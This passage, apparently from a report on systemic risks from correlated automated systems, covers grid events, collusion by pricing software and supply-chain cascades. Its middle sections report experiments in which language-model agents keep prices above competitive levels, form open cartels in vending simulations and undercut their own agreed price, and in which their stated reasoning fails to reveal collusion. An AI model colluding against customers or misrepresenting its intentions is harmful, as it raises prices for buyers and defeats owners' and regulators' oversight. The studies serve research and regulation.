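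The events could become more dangerous as data centres grow. Grid operators have long prepared for the sudden loss of a large power station, but not for the loss of this much consumption. Power stations can't reduce their output below a minimum level, so those already running at that level can't help. The July event removed nearly 4% of PJM's load in the morning. The same loss would be a larger share on a mild spring night, when total demand is lower.

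### New rules for data centres

Ride-through is the ability of equipment to stay connected to the grid during a brief voltage or frequency disturbance. NERC's mandatory standards did not cover data centres at the time of either event, so they didn't require ride-through.

In May 2026, NERC's *Essential Action to Industry* (2026) asked grid companies to take seven steps, including collecting data centres' protection settings, studying what would happen if many sites disconnected at once, and testing new sites by raising and lowering their voltage by 10%. Companies had to report their progress, but NERC could not penalise them for doing nothing.

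The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) set firmer deadlines in its *Order Directing the North American Electric Reliability Corporation to File Reliability Standard(s)* (2026), issued six days before the July event. The order gave NERC until 31 December to file the first mandatory standards and required a plan for a second phase by March 2027. The drafts listed in NERC's *Standards Announcement* (2026) cover connection studies, modelling data, communications and the coordination of protection equipment. PJM says minimum ride-through requirements will have to wait for the second phase.

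Patel (2026) reports in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that NERC and PJM each submitted proposals to FERC in November. PJM did not want to wait for a national ride-through standard. PJM (2026) proposed rules that would require new data centres of 50 MW or more to ride through ordinary disturbances from 16 January 2027, and would generally give existing ones a year to comply. PJM says these rules would have reduced the effects of the July event. It forecasts up to 30,000 MW of additional sites of this size by 2030.

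The size threshold could leave a gap. NERC was considering 20 MW in May, but by October the draft standards applied only from 50 MW, according to Walton (2026), in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*. The higher threshold spares smaller operators a lot of work, but it would exempt all 100 of the 40 MW sites in the example above, which together could still remove 4,000 MW.

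### What staying connected costs

Switching to batteries costs a data centre almost nothing, while a crashed rack of computers can be very expensive, so the owner has good reason to disconnect from the grid early. Power stations and other customers bear the cost of a sudden disconnection, and nobody charges the data centre for it.

When a site stays connected through a grid disturbance, the disturbance reaches further into the building. Savalia writes in POWER Magazine that some sites only need different settings, but others need changes to suppliers' software or a redesign that takes several years. Some existing equipment can't ride through disturbances at all. If he is right, PJM's one-year deadline will be too short for part of the industry. Owners would also have to install recorders, share their settings with grid planners and run voltage tests with their computers switched on.

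Savalia still favours ride-through, so he may not represent the companies that object most. He argues that data centres can't credibly sell flexibility to a grid operator if they have just disconnected without warning. In return, he wants utilities to publish how their breakers retry faulty lines, so that data centres can choose compatible settings.

Texas introduced its own ride-through rule in August 2026. In *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability*, Cooper (2026) argues that the rule has not slowed development there. But Cooper runs ON.energy, which sells battery systems for data centres and could gain from such rules. The first sites built to the Texas standard were about to open when he wrote, so it is too early to know how they will perform.

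### The Iberian blackout

Voltage also drove the blackout in mainland Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, but there the machines that disconnected were mostly power stations. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, concluded in its final report (2026) that several problems had combined, including oscillations on the grid, gaps in voltage control and rapid cuts in generation. As the voltage rose, generators disconnected one after another, and the system collapsed in less than half a minute.

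Generators can hold voltage down by absorbing reactive power, the part of the electrical flow that maintains electric and magnetic fields without doing useful work. When a generator absorbing reactive power disconnected, voltage rose further, making the next one more likely to disconnect. Many Spanish wind and solar plants also kept a fixed ratio between useful and reactive power, so they did not respond to the rising voltage.

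The loss of generation left too little power, so frequency fell. Automatic systems then cut off customers to restore the balance, the standard defence against a shortage. But with fewer customers connected, less current flowed through the lines, which tends to raise voltage, so the disconnections made the existing high-voltage problem worse.

In Virginia, the chain stopped after the second wave. Nearby generators absorbed reactive power, and automatic equipment and operators lowered the voltage. Spain's government reported in June 2025 that some power stations had disconnected before the voltage reached the level at which they were allowed to do so, whereas the Virginia data centres broke no NERC standard, because none applied to them.

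### A cheap hour becomes the new peak

Machines can also respond together to a price. Suppose a region has 200,000 electric cars that each need two hours of charging at 7 kilowatts. The utility announces that power will be cheapest from 2 to 4 am, when other demand is lowest. Every car's software schedules charging for those hours, so the cars add 1,400 MW of demand at 2 am.

| Two hours starting at | Other demand | With all cars in the cheapest period | With charging spread out |
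|---|---|---|---|
| 6 pm | 1,500 MW | 1,500 MW | 1,500 MW |
| 8 pm | 1,300 MW | 1,300 MW | 1,300 MW |
| 10 pm | 1,100 MW | 1,100 MW | 1,275 MW |
| Midnight | 900 MW | 900 MW | 1,275 MW |
| 2 am | 800 MW | 2,200 MW | 1,275 MW |
| 4 am | 900 MW | 900 MW | 1,275 MW |

The new peak of 2,200 MW is almost 50% higher than the old one. If the utility responds by making midnight the cheapest time, all the cars switch to charging then, and the peak becomes 2,300 MW.

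No set of announced prices reliably produces the last column. If one of the four late periods is even slightly cheaper, every car chooses it, and if they all cost the same, the prices don't determine which one each car chooses. The plant that would buy 80 units of water at $7.99 and none at $8.01 posed the same problem. The Olympic Peninsula trial avoided it because the thermostats bid different amounts and the auction served only as many as the line could carry.

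In *Residential Demand Response*, Muratori and Rizzoni (2016) simulated a large number of homes in which software scheduled each home's appliances and electric cars to minimise that home's bill. With simple time-varying prices, the homes' combined demand formed pronounced new peaks in the cheap hours. The researchers proposed giving different groups of customers different price schedules. This works even if all the homes use the same software, although neighbours may object to paying different prices for the same hour.

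### Would shared AI models act alike?

If thousands of companies use agents built on the same language model for ordering, bidding and choosing suppliers, one update from the model's developer could change how all those agents behave on the same day. This would not affect the relays that disconnected the Virginia data centres, because language models are too slow to replace them.

Using models from different developers may reduce shared mistakes less than it seems to. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered incorrectly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers. The questions were mostly exam-style, so the 60% figure can't be applied directly to supply decisions.

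In the typhoon experiment by Joo and colleagues, the three models that over-ordered after the storm warning came from two developers. The experiment had only one importer, but in reality every importer that used the port would read the same warning, and all of them might compete for the same ships.

There is also evidence against uniform behaviour. Runs of Long and colleagues' Beer Game diverged despite identical setups, and Australian batteries that shared an auto-bidder got different results. Companies also give their agents different instructions, budgets and data.

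Random differences between agents largely cancel out in a large group, but a shared bias does not. Suppose 100 importers each need 50 extra containers before a storm. Their agents order 150 each on average, with a standard deviation of 60, and their random variations are independent. Any one order is hard to predict, but the total will be about 15,000 containers, give or take 600, when only 5,000 are needed. The port would therefore see a predictable rush even though a company watching its own agent would see erratic orders.

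Companies may have little reason to avoid this. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that employers ranking job applicants can each gain by adopting the same, more accurate algorithm, even though together they end up with worse hires. An importer choosing the best available ordering agent could face the same conflict.

### Making machines respond differently

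Germany's rules once required small solar systems to disconnect as soon as the grid's frequency reached 50.2 hertz. On a sunny day, a modest surplus of power could have raised the frequency to that level and switched off thousands of megawatts at once, causing a severe shortage. From 2012, grid companies had to adjust roughly 300,000 systems, many of them to disconnect at different frequencies between 50.3 and 51.5 hertz.

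Staggering works here because each system that disconnects reduces the surplus, so later ones may not need to disconnect. In Virginia and Spain, by contrast, the voltage was too high and each disconnection raised it further. Staggered limits might have given operators more time, but the first disconnections would still have made the next ones more likely. In such cases it is better to keep the equipment connected and improve voltage control.

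Random delays work well for devices that all follow the same clock or price. Since 2022, British rules have required new home chargers for electric cars to wait a random time of up to ten minutes by default before responding to a signal. If the 200,000 cars in the example did this, demand would rise by about 140 MW a minute instead of 1,400 MW at once. After ten minutes, though, all the cars would be charging and the peak would still be 2,200 MW.

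A wider random choice would also solve the problem of the peak. Each car could choose 10 pm with a probability of 12.5%, midnight or 4 am with 27% each, and 2 am with 34%. If the cars chose independently, the total in each period would typically be within a few megawatts of the last column in the table. The cars could run identical software and still respond differently. Someone would have to calculate the probabilities each day from demand forecasts, and a driver who needed the car at midnight would need a way to opt out.

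Buying different equipment or models is another remedy, but it works only if they respond differently to the same event. Although the Virginia data centres had several kinds of backup system in 2024, most of the lasting loss came at the third dip because many sites used the same counting rule.

Testing machines one at a time can miss these group reactions. Every data centre that switched smoothly to its batteries would have passed a test of its own reliability. NERC therefore wants planners to simulate faults that could remove many sites from the grid at once. Companies could test AI agents similarly, by giving hundreds of simulated buyers the same storm warning and adding up their orders. But no single company knows which models and instructions the others use. A grid operator can ask for protection settings when a data centre applies for a connection, but a port or a chemical supplier usually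 has no such power over its customers.

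## Prices kept high by bidding and pricing software

Unlike data centres that disconnect at the same moment, sellers whose programs all keep prices high gain from acting alike, at their customers' expense. If the sellers' managers agreed on a price, they would be running an illegal cartel. But competitors can also keep prices high without an agreement, if each expects a price cut to start a price war. Economists call this tacit collusion, and people practised it long before pricing software existed.

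### When undercutting doesn't pay

Suppose two producers sell identical solvent that costs $10 a drum to make. Buyers take 100 drums a week at any price up to $20, always from the cheaper producer. If both charge $20, each sells 50 drums and makes $500 a week. If one cuts its price to $19, it sells all 100 drums and makes $900 that week. Its rival then charges $12 for two weeks, and the first producer has to match that price.

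| Week | Profit if both charge $20 | Profit of a producer that undercuts in week 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500 | $900 |
| 2 | $500 | $100 |
| 3 | $500 | $100 |
| 4 | $500 | $500 |
| Total | $2,000 | $1,600 |

The undercutter gains $400 in the first week and loses $800 in the next two. Later losses count for less, so let *δ* be what a dollar next week is worth today. Undercutting doesn't pay if

400 × (*δ* + *δ*²) ≥ 400

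This holds when *δ* is at least about 0.62. Almost any company values next week's dollar at more than 62 cents, so both keep charging $20.

The arrangement is weaker if price cuts are hard to see. If the rival takes three weeks to notice a cut, the undercutter gains $1,200 before the price war costs it $800. More sellers also weaken the arrangement. With four producers, each makes only $250 a week at the high price, so undercutting gains $650 in the first week, and each week of price war costs the undercutter $200. The war would have to last at least four weeks to outweigh the gain.

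### Programs that learned it by trial and error

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed that simple programs can discover such strategies by themselves. They used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table of how valuable each price seems to be, given the prices both sellers charged in the last round. After each round it updates one entry:

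new estimate = (1 − *α*) × old estimate + *α* × (profit this round + *δ* × best estimate for next round)

Here *α* sets how fast the program learns. With 15 possible prices, the table has 3,375 entries. The programs started by choosing prices at random and experimented less over time. They were given no information about the market, no way to communicate, and no instruction to collude.

The researchers scored the programs' profits on a scale from 0% (full competition) to 100% (monopoly). Two programs scored 70–90%, depending on the learning settings. With one typical setting, the score was 85% for two programs, 64% for three and 56% for four.

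High prices alone could mean that the programs had learned badly, so the researchers forced one program to cut its price and watched the other. The rival cut its own price in the next round, and both usually returned to the old prices within five to seven rounds. The initial cut lost money in more than 95% of cases. Programs with no memory of past prices, which can't retaliate against a price cut, priced close to the competitive level.

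Learning took about 850,000 rounds with one mid-range setting, which is eight years at one price every five minutes. Prices began to rise much earlier, but few companies would let a program set random prices for months.

### Language models need no training period

AI agents built on language models avoid this delay. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two GPT-4 agents in the same kind of market. Each agent saw up to 100 rounds of prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion or that the competitor was software. Over 42 runs of 300 rounds, prices typically settled well above the competitive level.

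Small changes in the agents' instructions affected their prices. Agents came close to monopoly profits when their instructions repeated the importance of profit. They charged less when the instructions pointed out that a lower price sells more, though still more than competitive sellers would. To find out why, the researchers returned to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. This increased the agent's price by about 5% of a monopolist's markup, and a sentence about undercutting reduced it by about as much.

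Fish and colleagues repeated the test in February 2026 with GPT-5.2. Its average price was 1.79, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92. It captured about 43% of the extra profit by Calvano's measure. GPT-4 captured more with the same instructions, so stronger models don't necessarily collude more.

Buyers can collude too. In repeated auctions, two agents that valued the item equally bid low when reminded that lower bids mean higher profits, and each made an average profit of 11.5% of the item's value. When reminded that higher bids win more often, they made 0.6%. A supplier selling to a few automated plants could lose money if the plants' agents bid low in the same way.

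A company might also unintentionally train its agent to collude. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), a program repeatedly rewrote the agents' instructions to increase profit. The agents then kept prices high more steadily than before, and did so in markets they had not encountered. Companies routinely tune software for profit, so collusion seems more likely to arise this way than from an owner asking for it.

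### Price-fixing in simulated businesses

The agents in these experiments could communicate only through their prices. In Arena, a test by the AI testing company Andon Labs, each agent runs a vending machine at the same location as its rivals and can send them emails, goods and money. According to TechFeed, Andon Labs scores the agents only on their final bank balance.

Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel in an early version of the test. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that a later model still joined cartels, but less often. But Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the later Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three models to start price collusion in the Arena. It also formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations.

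In July 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 competed in a vending simulation that covered one year. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that they used pseudonyms in their emails. Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account, in which all three were buying drinks at $1.50 and Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol charged $2.14, giving up one cent of a 65-cent margin to become the cheapest seller. It finished the round first with about $7,400.

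These were open agreements, which existing law covers, and the emails would be good evidence. The simulation did not include a competition authority, so it shows more about what the models may do to make money than about how they would act at a company that had warned them about the law.

### Why electricity bidding suits tacit collusion

*Addressing the risk of algorithmic collusion* is a staff paper from the Australian Energy Market Commission (AEMC), which writes the rules for the country's main power market. WattClarity reported its release in September 2025, more than a year after staff wrote it.

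The paper finds most of the conditions for tacit collusion in this market. Every megawatt-hour is alike, so sellers compete on price. Building and connecting a new plant can take more than three years, and the ten largest companies produced nearly 80% of the power in 2023. Most customers use the same amount whatever the wholesale price. Since 2021 the market has settled payments every five minutes instead of every half hour, which by AEMC's count raised interactions between competitors from 48 to 288 a day.

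Generators can also see much of what their rivals are doing. The market operator publishes data on network limits for every five-minute forecast, and some companies sell software that works out competitors' expected output from this data. A generator can therefore change its bid and see whose output changes. In the solvent example, by contrast, the rival took three weeks to notice a price cut, and the cut was profitable only because of that delay.

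The staff worry most about generators moving small quantities into higher price bands. Suppose five generators each offer 100 megawatts (MW) at $50 per megawatt-hour, their costs are $30, and demand is 465 MW. The price is $50, and each sells 93 MW for a profit of $1,860 an hour. If each moves 10 MW into a $90 band, only 450 MW is left at $50 and the price rises to $90. Each still sells 93 MW but now makes $5,580 an hour. The price would reach $90 even if one of the five kept its whole offer at $50. A generator that tried this alone would lose about $150 an hour, so it can test whether the others follow at little cost.

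Fixed-price contracts reduce a generator's incentive to keep market prices high. If it has already sold 80 of its 93 MW at a fixed price, the higher market price earns it an extra $520 an hour, instead of $3,720 without the contract. But if market prices stay high, new contracts also become more expensive, which may weaken this protection.

### When rivals use the same bidding software

A shared vendor could raise prices even if no program learned to punish competitors. If one company's software bids for half the batteries in a region, it could in effect run them as a single large seller. The Australian Energy Regulator (AER) raised this concern in its 2026 consultation on bidding rules.

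Fluence, the auto-bidder company, replied that its system keeps customers' units apart, so the software bidding for one battery has no information about any other. It said customers also set up the software differently, and that it knows of none that uses the default settings. Neoen, which owns large batteries, accepted that the market could suffer if enough batteries relied on one vendor without such separation, but asked regulators to consider the market power of companies that own many plants.

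Separation prevents the software from planning for several owners at once, but similar forecasts can still produce similar bids. This could raise or lower prices, depending on the forecast.

The AER's August 2026 bulletin says the regulator expects every bid made through a vendor to reflect the individual owner's equipment, portfolio and commercial aims, and warns that vendors may be liable for breaches in which they are involved. AFMA's *Rebidding and Technical Parameters Guideline* (2026), a submission from Australia's financial markets association, argues that provisions on involvement in a breach are for "getaway drivers, not car manufacturers", and calls the AER's reading of the law extremely aggressive.

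### The industry's case

Fluence insists that its software only carries out human traders' strategies. It also argues that the software works differently from programs that learn by trial and error. Calvano's programs learned from their rivals' reactions, whereas Fluence's software plans around a price forecast. This difference matters because a program that treats prices as given has no reason to punish a rival. However, Fluence's list of settings includes a "price elasticity assumption", which suggests that the software can allow for the effect of its own bids on the price. If so, a large owner could use it to raise prices without collusion by holding back power, as plant A did with water.

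The human role may also be smaller than Fluence suggests. AEMC staff had heard of teams with nobody on duty overnight while an auto-bidder was running. That would break the rules, but the staff describe the evidence as anecdotal.

Currently Speaking's *Bidding algorithms*, an industry commentary, calls tacit collusion in this market far-fetched. Battery owners have different aims, since some also sell power to households and others have long-term contracts to fulfil. If most batteries followed one strategy, an owner could profit by using a different one.

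The experiments only partly support this. When one of Calvano's two sellers had half the other's costs, the programs still captured 76% of the extra profit. When Fish and colleagues paired agents with different instructions, both charged more than the competitive price, but the one more inclined to undercut earned more. Owners with different aims may find it harder to keep prices high than sellers that differ only in costs or instructions.

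Currently Speaking's strongest argument is that auto-bidders let new companies compete with the established power companies, because a battery owner no longer needs a trading floor. AEMC staff agree that the software lowers this barrier. But RenewEconomy's *Regulator outlines fears of AIs and battery trading collusion* points out that the established companies own or control many of the new batteries.

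### Has anyone seen it happen?

Australian regulators think auto-bidders could collude, but they have not reported a case. RenewEconomy notes that batteries set an average price of $478 per megawatt-hour in the June quarter of 2025, nearly three times the average for gas plants. Batteries store energy for the hours when power is scarcest, so this higher price isn't evidence of collusion.

Fluence is confident that collusion "is not occurring", but it can't see inside its competitors' systems, and outsiders lack good ways to check. Through its *Open market monitoring project* (2026), Energy Consumers Australia is paying the University of New South Wales to develop tools that could detect collusion. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) says there is little public data on companies' use of language models for pricing because the practice is new.

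The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations. In a 2020 study cited by AEMC staff, Assad and colleagues found that stations' margins rose by 9% on average after they adopted pricing software, and by 29% in areas with only two stations. Petrol stations are easier to study because each local market has few sellers.

### Why competition law looks for an agreement

A law against high prices in themselves would be hard to apply. The solvent producers charge $20 because each expects the other to react to a price cut, and a court can't sensibly order them to ignore each other. Courts applying competition law therefore look for an agreement or other contact between rivals, but tacit collusion involves neither.

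*Algorithmic Collusion and Australian Competition Law* (Chan, 2021) concludes that Australian law does not prohibit algorithmic collusion in the power market. Staff at the Australian Energy Market Commission (AEMC) are less certain because no court has ruled on the question.

Neither a pricing agent's stated intentions nor its written reasoning reliably shows whether it will keep prices high. A shopkeeper could ask a chatbot whether it would collude, as Fish and colleagues did with GPT-4, get a firm no, and still end up with high prices after using it to set them. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) tested nine language models in markets with two and three sellers. The model whose stated reasoning best matched the structure of its decisions still kept prices above the competitive level in both types of market.

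Authorities can still hold companies responsible for not understanding their software. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department, who said in May 2026: "'The model did it' is not compliance."

Regulators and researchers have discussed several remedies for the Australian market:

| Remedy | Proposed or discussed by | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Make generators report changes in their use of AI | Chan | Deciding which changes count |
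| Extend the ban on "concerted practices" to companies that knew of tacit collusion and took no reasonable steps to stop it | Chan | Companies may avoid useful software |
| Publish less market data, or publish it later | AEMC staff and Chan | Independent researchers may lose the data too |
| Test and certify each bidding program, and be able to suspend it | AER | Fluence expects high costs, and Neoen says it can't run its batteries without the software |
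| Encourage new competitors and customers who respond to prices | AEMC staff | Slow to take effect |

The AER's August bulletin doesn't require certification. Energy ministers have asked the AEMC to lead further work on bidding programs, and AFMA wants the AER to wait for that work. The consumer group JEC wants stronger rules and wants the AER to monitor AI bidding for implicit collusion.

AEMC staff consider more competition and flexible demand the most effective remedies for collusion. They work even if nobody can detect it. If large users in the five-generator example would give up 20 MW rather than pay more than $60, moving capacity into the $90 band would raise the price only to $60.

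## How one failure spreads across industries

A factory can survive paying too much for power, but it can't run without any. If a power cut also stops the waterworks, and the power station needs that water, the failure spreads back to the power station.

### Power that needs water, and water that needs power

Suppose each unit of power takes 0.2 units of water to produce, and each unit of water takes 0.3 units of power. To deliver one unit of power to customers, the power station must also make the power that the waterworks uses. If *P* and *W* are the total amounts produced,

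*P* = 1 + 0.3*W*  and  *W* = 0.2*P*

so *P* = 1 / (1 − 0.06), or about 1.064. The loop between the two industries takes only about 6% extra power, which makes their dependence look minor.

But these figures describe a system that is already running. If the water stops, the power station produces nothing, whether it needs 0.2 units of water or 0.02. Once the water supply and the power station have both stopped, neither can restart without the other.

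A small buffer is enough to break the deadlock. Suppose a tank holds a thousandth of the water the power station normally uses in an hour. If the station uses this water to generate power and sends all of that power to the waterworks, the waterworks produces almost 17 times as much water as the tank held. After three rounds, there is enough water for full output. A real restart takes longer because operators have to reconnect the grid piece by piece while keeping supply and demand balanced.

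Most large power stations need electricity to start. FERC and NERC's *Blackstart and Next-Start Resource Availability in the Texas Interconnection* (2023) describes how operators restart a grid after a total blackout. They begin with a black-start unit, which can start without outside power. It sends electricity along an isolated stretch of the grid, called a cranking path, to a second power station, which can then help start others. A gas-fired black-start unit still needs fuel, though, and may depend on pipelines and processing plants that have also lost power.

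### When an industry's size is a poor guide

In 1978 the economist Charles Hulten proved a simple rule for how much trouble in one industry affects a whole economy. In an efficient, competitive economy, for a small loss of productivity,

percentage fall in total output = industry's sales ÷ GDP × percentage loss of productivity

*The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) points out that Walmart and electricity production each have sales of roughly 4% of American GDP. By Hulten's rule, a 1% loss of productivity in either would reduce national output by about 0.04%. Yet losing most of the country's electricity would be worse than losing most of Walmart.

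The rule fails for large shocks because it values every lost unit at the original price. In the earlier example of two plants sharing a reservoir, the shadow price of water was $8 a unit. If the reservoir lost 50 of its 100 units, the rule would give a loss of $400. The actual loss would be $525, because the shadow price rises to $13 as water gets scarcer. Valuing the lost units at the average of the two prices, $10.50, gives the correct loss.

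Baqaee and Farhi made a similar correction for the oil shocks of the 1970s. World oil sales rose from 2% of GDP in 1972 to almost 8% in 1980, according to *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy* (Baqaee, 2025). Allowing for this rise increased the estimated damage from 0.23% to 0.61% of world output.

The size of the error depends on how easily users can replace the missing input. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero if nothing can replace the input. The table shows the loss of output in a simple economy where electricity is 4% of costs and the supply of everything else stays the same.

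| Elasticity of substitution | Output lost if 1% of electricity disappears | Output lost if half disappears |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04% | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.04% | 3.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.04% | 11% |
| 0.1 | 0.04% | 29% |

A 1% shortage does about the same damage in every row, so it is hard to predict the damage from a large shortage based on experience with small ones. Baqaee and Farhi cite several studies that found short-run elasticities well below 1, and sometimes close to zero, for the inputs companies buy from each other.

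Individual companies are usually easier to replace than whole industries. If Walmart closed, its customers could shop elsewhere, so Hulten's rule may overstate the damage from losing one company.

### A few central suppliers

If an economy has *n* industries of equal size, and each has good and bad years independently, the ups and downs should tend to cancel out. The percentage swings in total output should shrink in proportion to 1/√*n*. With 400 industries, they would be a twentieth as large as the swings in a single one.

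Acemoglu, Carvalho and colleagues showed in *The Network Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* (2012) that when an economy has many industries, their separate good and bad years largely cancel out, even if every industry buys equally from all the others. Dense trade is therefore not dangerous in itself. But if one industry supplies all the rest, its bad years affect them all, however many there are.

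They found that the American economy, which they divided into 474 industries, is closer to this second case because a few industries supply a disproportionate share of the inputs. They estimate that the swings shrink more slowly than 1/*n*<sup>0.15</sup>. Ignoring constant factors, with 400 industries the swings would shrink only to about 40% of their original size, instead of 5%.

Competitors can depend on each other through shared suppliers. In November 2008 Ford's chief executive asked the US Senate to support General Motors and Chrysler, Ford's main rivals. He argued that if they collapsed, their suppliers would be in trouble, which could severely disrupt Ford's production within days.

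Company-level data show a similar concentration. *Quantifying firm-level economic systemic risk from nation-wide supply networks* (2021) estimates that 0.035% of the companies in one country were so central that any one of them failing would affect about 23% of national production.

Two failures together can do far more damage than the sum of their separate effects. Customers can usually replace one failed supplier, but not if its substitutes have failed too. *Catastrophic disruption cascades driven by the nonlinearity of systemic risk* (Fialkowski, Havlin and Thurner, 2026) used tax records to reconstruct the trade between roughly 100,000 companies in Ecuador and simulated failures among them. In the network around the shrimp and crustacean industry, the failure of one cargo handler cut output by 6.5% and the failure of another cut it by 0.2%, but the failure of both cut it by 35%.

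If both companies in the most extreme pair failed, output in the national network would fall by 94%, 257 times the sum of their separate effects. Such pairs are very rare. Of two million random pairs, only 0.14% did more than four times the damage of the two separate failures added together. The researchers found the worst combinations by simulating the failure of 100 or 500 companies at once and narrowing down which ones were responsible.

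The 94% figure comes from a simulation, and companies in a real crisis would improvise in ways the model can't capture. It is still a reason to worry about correlated responses, because if competing suppliers use the same software, one fault could stop both a supplier and the competitors that would replace it.

### The 2011 earthquake in Japan

Economists used the March 2011 earthquake in Japan, and the tsunami and nuclear accident that followed, to measure how a local disaster spreads. The four worst-hit prefectures produced only 4.6% of the country's output. Their growth fell by 2.2 percentage points, which by itself would have lowered national growth by about 0.1 points.

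*Supply Chain Disruptions* (Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues, 2020) compared companies linked to the disaster area with others further away in the supply network. It used a credit agency's records of who traded with whom, which covered about half of Japan's companies.

| Link to companies in the disaster area | Fall in sales growth (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Customers | 3.8 |
| Suppliers | 3.1 |
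| Customers' customers | 2.8 |
| Suppliers' suppliers | 2.1 |

The damage therefore spread to customers, who lacked inputs, and to suppliers, who lost orders. Using an economic model fitted to these data, Carvalho and colleagues estimated that the disaster cut national growth by 0.47 percentage points in the following year. Growth had averaged 0.6% a year in the previous decade. They estimated that the loss would have been 0.21 points without trade links between the disaster area and the rest of the country.

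The sales figures are stronger evidence than the national estimate, which depends on the model. Other researchers have blamed the long slump in industrial production on the loss of electricity after the earthquake. A general power shortage could explain part of the national decline, but not why companies with trading partners in the disaster area did worse than those without.

### A model of two networks that fail together

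In *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, the physicists Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009) modeled circular dependence more abstractly, using a network of power stations and a network of computers. Each station depends on one computer for control, and each computer depends on one station for power. A station or computer works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the main part of its own network.

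Suppose some power stations fail. The computers they powered stop, which cuts other computers off from the main network. The stations that depended on any of these computers then stop, which may isolate more stations. The cascade continues until no more parts break away.

If the links are random and each station or computer has four on average, a single network keeps a large connected part until three quarters of its members have failed. Two dependent networks collapse once about 39% of one network has failed. Just below that threshold, about 31% of each network still works, but a slightly larger initial failure leaves almost nothing working.

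Extra links can also protect a network less than expected. A single network with a few highly connected hubs usually survives random failures well, but in the two-network model, a hub may depend on a poorly connected partner and fail when that partner fails.

The model treats electricity somewhat like a disease that spreads between neighbours, which is misleading. When a power line fails, its load moves to other lines, and the next one to fail may be hundreds of kilometres away. Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, simulated failures in 40 areas of the eastern American grid. A measure based only on connections was a poor guide to the size of individual blackouts. Many failures that left at least 90% of the connections to generators intact still caused very large blackouts.

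The model also leaves out the benefits of connecting the networks. Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, simulated the Polish grid with a communications network that let a control centre measure overloads and adjust supply or demand before more lines failed. More links between the two networks made large blackouts less likely, even when power cuts could disable some of the communications. The links did harm only in a version where losing communications immediately shut down the local power equipment, an assumption the researchers consider unrealistic.

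Buldyrev and colleagues' result is therefore a warning about systems in which each part depends on a single partner and has no buffer. A power station that can run for a day without its computer is much less vulnerable than one in the model.

### Texas in February 2021

The February 2021 freeze tested these loops between real industries. According to FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages* (2021), the trouble began about a week before the worst of the cold, when ice stopped wind turbines and gas wells started to freeze. On the evening of 14 February, electricity demand in Texas reached a winter record of 69,871 MW. Power stations then began to fail in large numbers.

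At 1:20 am on 15 February, the state's grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), ordered utilities to cut off 1,000 MW of customers. It soon ordered more cuts, but frequency kept falling as more power stations failed. At one point, the operators had nine minutes to prevent another 17,000 MW of power stations from disconnecting automatically, which could have blacked out the whole grid. They succeeded by cutting off more customers. By that evening the cuts had reached 20,000 MW, and they continued for nearly three days.

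Some of these cuts hit gas facilities that supplied the power stations. With less gas, the stations produced less electricity, which forced further cuts. An automated dispatch program would have made the same mistake if its data had not shown which customers supplied fuel to the grid.

Most of the damage probably came from the cold hitting the gas and power industries at once, rather than from the loop between them. According to FERC's *Final report February 2021 freeze underscores winterization recommendations*, freezing weather caused 43.3% of the fall in gas production. Lost power caused 21.5%, and some of that power was lost to fallen lines rather than deliberate cuts. Across Texas and the neighbouring states, frozen equipment at power stations caused 44% of power station failures, and problems with gas supply caused about 27%. Multiplying 27% by 21.5% gives a crude estimate that the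 loop accounted for roughly 6% of these failures.

The failure then spread to the water supply. Power cuts and burst pipes reduced water pressure, and more than 14 million people had to boil their drinking water. The city of Denton lost its gas supply and had to cut electricity to nursing homes and water pumping stations.

The effects also reached companies outside Texas, because the state has nearly three quarters of America's capacity for basic chemicals and as much as 80% of that capacity was offline after the storm. At least 210 people died, and economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated the losses to the Texas economy at $80–130 billion.

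Links to other grids reduced the damage outside Texas. A neighbouring grid operator, MISO, imported up to 13,000 MW from regions with milder weather and passed some of it on to another, SPP. Texas could import only slightly more than 1,000 MW. MISO and SPP together cut about 3,400 MW of demand, compared with 20,000 MW in Texas. But the cold also disabled fewer of their power stations, so imports explain only part of the difference.

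A complete blackout in Texas might have lasted weeks. The state's 28 black-start units, which would have had to restart the grid, all used gas as their main fuel, according to Gas Processing News' *Texas (U.S.) grid over relies on natural gas to restore power* (2023). *Texas power grid too reliant on natural gas* adds that 82% of them had an outage or reduced output during the storm. They were therefore vulnerable to the same cold and gas shortage as the grid itself.

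In their 2023 study, FERC and NERC recommended storing gas away from the power stations and testing whether black-start units with a backup fuel can start on that fuel alone. They also wanted the gas and electricity industries to write a joint restart plan that reconnects the most important gas facilities early. These recommendations are voluntary.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

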